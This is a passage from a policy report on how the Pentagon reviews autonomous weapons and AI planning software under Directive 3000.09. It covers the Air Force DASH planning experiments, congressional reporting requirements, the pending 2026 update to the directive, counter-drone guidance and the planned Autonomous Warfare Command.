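Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2026 that the department had used many such AI decision-support systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Clark was concerned that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer, whereas the many specialists on a conventional planning staff check one another's work.

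The Pentagon does not appear to have published any finding that the directive covers Maven. Its officials say that people make the decisions, which would make Maven a decision-support tool. That description fits when an officer examines each target, but it would fit less well if a headquarters connected Maven's output directly to a launcher.

A similar distinction has come up in Pentagon contracts for newer AI models. Anthropic said the department used Claude for operational planning, among other tasks, but the company refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found in April that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model within such weapons. The department could still be using the same models heavily in planning, and a machine-assembled kill chain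 could involve both uses.

### The Air Force experiments

In 2025 the Air Force ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) at a battle-management center in Las Vegas. Companies and military programmers supplied software, and crews of battle managers worked through simulated combat problems with and without it.

The second experiment, in the summer, focused on matching a target with the aircraft or other unit that should deal with it. The Air Force said the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and that two of the companies' programs produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a crew could read. The Air Force reported that the software made errors about as often as people did.

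Major General Robert Claude gave a more cautious account at a conference that September. The software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the software's plans were viable, since a plan might rely on a sensor that would not work in the weather, for example. Claude expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

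The software was about 400 times as fast per plan. But if an officer needed one minute to check each plan, writing and checking would take 19 minutes for the three human plans and a little over ten minutes for the ten machine plans. That is about six minutes per human plan and one per machine plan, so the software's overall speed advantage would fall to about sixfold. The officer could save more time by checking only the highest-ranked plan, but would then depend on the software's ranking.

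Results were better in the third experiment, later in 2025. The Air Force reported that software produced recommendations up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and that 97 percent of the best program's solutions were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid.

This is strong evidence that good planning software can outperform a rushed crew in a simulation. However, the 97 percent figure is for the best program, and a commander may be using another. Even with the best one, if errors were independent, a set of ten plans would have about a one-in-four chance of including at least one unsound plan. A tactically valid plan can also target the wrong ship.

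In these experiments the software made recommendations to people, who made the decisions, so the Air Force treats the programs as decision support. They would not need senior review anyway, because they are experiments.

### The public record of senior review

In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, which is still the Pentagon's clearest statement on the subject. A Congressional Research Service report from that year, which Human Rights Watch cites, also found no weapon known to have undergone the review.

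Breaking Defense offered two possible explanations for the 2019 statement. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. The exemptions suggest a third, since a highly autonomous weapon that only defends a ship or a base needs neither a review nor a waiver.

The 2023 revision may have reduced the need for senior review of some weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the new exemption for uncrewed vehicles relies heavily on the word "defending." He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog, which the Army could equip with an autonomous cannon for self-defense without senior approval. If the robot wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them. The exemption requires an operator to supervise the cannon, but a weapon exempted as defensive could still do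 a good deal of attacking.

After the revision, officials stopped saying whether any weapon had gone through the process. DefenseScoop asked repeatedly in 2023, and in September a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The spokesperson later declined to say whether this was official policy. Horowitz said conversations about different systems were always going on, but he would not comment on any of them.

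The most informative answer came in August 2023 from a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy, whom DefenseScoop did not name. The expert said "we have started that process" but added that they might not be able to say more because "it's not unclassified". This suggests that at least one weapon had entered review by then. The remarks don't show which weapon it was or whether the reviewers approved it.

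Large drone programs do not prove that other senior reviews have taken place, because a drone that flies itself can still be semi-autonomous. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, an effort to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Hicks, the deputy secretary who had signed the new directive, said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

Officials were still disclosing little in December 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a primer updated on March 26, noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly named any weapon that the reviewers approved or refused, or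 that received a waiver.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has responded with three reporting requirements in successive annual defense acts.

| Defense act | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | Lethal autonomous weapons approved, refused, under review or given a waiver | By December 31 each year from 2025 to 2029 |
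| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

Section 1066, in the U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, is the most ambitious reporting requirement. The first report was to cover "all relevant time periods", as the secretary of defense determined them, so it could go back to 2012. It should show whether the 2019 statement was due to there being no autonomous weapons or to a series of waivers. Each later report covers only the time since the previous one.

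The Congressional Research Service's primer appeared almost three months after the first report was due. It describes the requirement but does not mention a completed report, so it does not show whether the Pentagon delivered one.

Section 1061, the U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, is also law. Besides requiring notice of each waiver, it adds legal reviews to the annual report, so the Pentagon must list any lethal autonomous weapon whose legal review under the directive was waived. The 2023 waiver clause doesn't exclude legal review from what can be waived, and Section 1061 partly makes up for this by making it harder to skip that review without telling Congress.

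Congress could still lose track of a long-running waiver. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defense acts, that the reports might not mention waivers from earlier years. If the Navy got a six-month waiver for the missile boat and then extended it for three years, Congress would hear about the original waiver but not necessarily the extension. The commentary recommends requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

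For mosaic warfare, a bigger limitation is that the annual reports cover only "lethal autonomous weapon systems", a term that section 1066 does not define. The missile boat would belong in a report if its software searched for warships and the Navy had sent it for review. The chain that lists four warships for an admiral's approval is probably semi-autonomous, so it probably would not belong in one. The frigate's defensive gun is exempt from review, so it would not appear among the reviewed weapons. The control system itself would not appear among them either if the Pentagon regarded it as decision support.

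The two sections of law require the Pentagon to submit its reports and waiver notices to the congressional defense committees in unclassified form, but it may put details in a classified annex. Neither requires anyone to publish the reports or notices.

### Whether the 2023 directive is still in force

In June 2026, President Trump set a 90-day deadline, ending September 3, for updating the directive. On July 24, Just Security described the update as still pending. No new text had become public by early December, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a version it has not released.

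The order required the secretary to update the directive, so the 2023 rules would remain in force until the secretary did. By contrast, the same White House order immediately canceled an earlier presidential memorandum on AI and national security.

An unreleased update would depart from past practice, because the Department of Defense cleared the 2023 directive for public release. The department would also have had to tell the defense committees about the change within 30 days. If it had issued the update on the September deadline, lawmakers should have known by October 3. The 2023 text is the latest public version, but it may not contain the current rules.

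The order gives only general guidance on what should change. The update must account for rapid progress in AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the order's wider policy, which includes rigorous testing and the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The updated directive could satisfy the order by making senior review faster or by requiring it for fewer weapons.

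Two former officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* were not alarmed by the order itself. Horowitz saw more continuity than change in it and thought updating the directive made sense as technology changed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. He favored speed but warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen."

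Other signals from the Pentagon favor speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 AI strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memo does not change the directive's review rules, but Hegseth is also responsible for the directive's update.

Another part of the June order might matter more for planning software. It gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Those methods could apply to a control system whether or not it counts as a weapon. The public might not see them, however, because the order allows classified versions.

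Congress might also change the rules. The House committee's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy, far longer than the president did. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the new policy would need procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping each use of force. That would help assign responsibility in a kill chain where an admiral approves the plan, a staff officer runs the software and a crew launches the missile.

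The Senate committee's more detailed draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. This could be especially valuable for a mosaic force, where two units might each work properly but cause problems together. The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against a realistic enemy. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might have more to test with far fewer people.

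The Senate draft does not directly address waivers, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them. They think Congress could keep some flexibility by having the new rules expire after a year or two unless it renewed them.

### Who holds the review powers

The 2023 directive gives particular offices the power to approve a weapon or waive its review. The table lists the officials who took those offices in 2025.

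| Office | Official | Power under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Elbridge Colby | Approves before development and before fielding |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | General Christopher Mahoney | Approves before development and before fielding |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Emil Michael | Approves before development |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Michael Duffey | Approves before fielding |
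| Deputy secretary of defense | Steve Feinberg | Can waive the review |

Michael was still in office in June 2026, when Gallego sent him a copy of the letter about the directive. He is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer and has a leading part in its push to adopt AI. The same official may therefore promote a technology and decide whether a weapon that uses it can enter development. The other two reviewers provide some balance, since all three must approve.

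The Pentagon has also reorganized the programs that would bring weapons to these reviewers. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to senior leaders instead of through a military service. Putting these programs under one manager could make it easier to notice when a drone and a missile from separate projects form one autonomous weapon. It would help less with software that belongs to a different office.

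### The counter-drone guidance

Faster approvals are most likely to affect networked weapons soon in drone defense. In late September 2026, Hegseth issued guidance meant to speed up the purchase and use of weapons against unauthorized drones, followed by a corrected version dated November 5. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that senior officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

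The guidance covers buying and fielding these weapons as well as using them, so it could affect some of the same decisions as senior review. But Vincent's account does not mention Directive 3000.09 or suggest that the guidance changes which weapons need senior approval.

Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from senior review. The exemption for defending crewed bases would cover guns that fire automatically at a swarm attacking an air base while a soldier watches and can stop the guns, and the exemption for non-lethal force would cover jammers.

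The guidance may matter more when it is unclear whether a weapon needs senior review. If the base's software also sent a missile to attack the truck that launched the drones, the missile would no longer just be intercepting an attack. A careful official might want to ask the working group whether the weapon needed senior review, but if that delayed a commander's request to use it, someone might have to record the delay as a risk. The guidance, as Vincent describes it, has no matching record for approvals that came too quickly.

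The corrected version also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, instead of through a deputy general counsel for the new portfolio managers. It drops a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a "fielding review". The Pentagon gave Vincent no immediate explanation. Lawyers still have to complete the reviews, but the reviews now pass through an organization whose job is to get counter-drone weapons into use.

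### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such authorities usually let a command train its own forces and buy some of its own equipment, as US Special Operations Command does. Hegseth wanted to combine procurement with operations so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs could adapt weapons quickly.

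The Autonomous Warfare Command does not fully exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets a goal of starting initial operations by October 1, 2027. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's purchasing and other powers with Congress by December 31, 2026, and to nominate its commander by January 7. A new command of this kind needs legislation, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included permission for one in its draft defense bill. The memo suggests that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

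Vincent does not report any transfer of senior review to the new command. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that needed approval would still go to the same senior officials, whoever bought it. But the command could affect whether a weapon is judged to need approval. At present, a service usually develops a weapon and a regional commander uses it, so the people who classify the weapon are not the ones waiting for it in a war. A command that both developed and used weapons could classify its own kill chain as semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt from senior review, with fewer outsiders involved.

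A single command could also do the job better, because it could test drones, boats and planning software together, which separate programs have little reason to do. It would know when two weapons shared the same control system and could present them to the reviewers as one. The result depends heavily on whether the command has testers and lawyers who can resist pressure from its own operators. In June, Gallego asked whether an existing Pentagon group for autonomous warfare had staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm.

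Rapid adaptation would also make it harder to judge when software updates add up to a change that needs a new review. Hegseth's plan moves more decisions and money toward frontline units, while the 2023 directive keeps approval of substantially modified autonomous weapons in Washington.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders do not know how many weapons have gone through senior review, how many the reviewers rejected, or whether the deputy secretary has ever granted a waiver. Even a complete list of approved weapons would not show what officials counted as part of each weapon, which is the most important decision for mosaic warfare. For example, an entry that named a missile would not reveal whether the reviewers had examined the software that sends it targets.

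Decisions that a weapon is exempt are just as hard to see. Officials must document them, but the annual reports to Congress need not include them. The working group may have advised a program that its kill chain was semi-autonomous because a commander approves a list of targets. If so, the Pentagon has already answered one of the hardest questions about machine-assembled kill chains, and outsiders cannot learn the answer.

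Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who knew that a missile could choose its own targets, and how it recognized them, could design better decoys. The spokesperson could say in 2019 that no weapon had needed review without revealing anything about any weapon, but saying that one had might draw attention to a secret program.

The same argument is weaker for general rules. For example, the Pentagon could publicly explain whether it would treat a hypothetical drone, planning program and missile as one weapon system. It could also report yearly totals of approvals, refusals and waivers without naming the weapons. DefenseScoop noted in 2023 that the department had given no explicit reason for refusing to comment at all.
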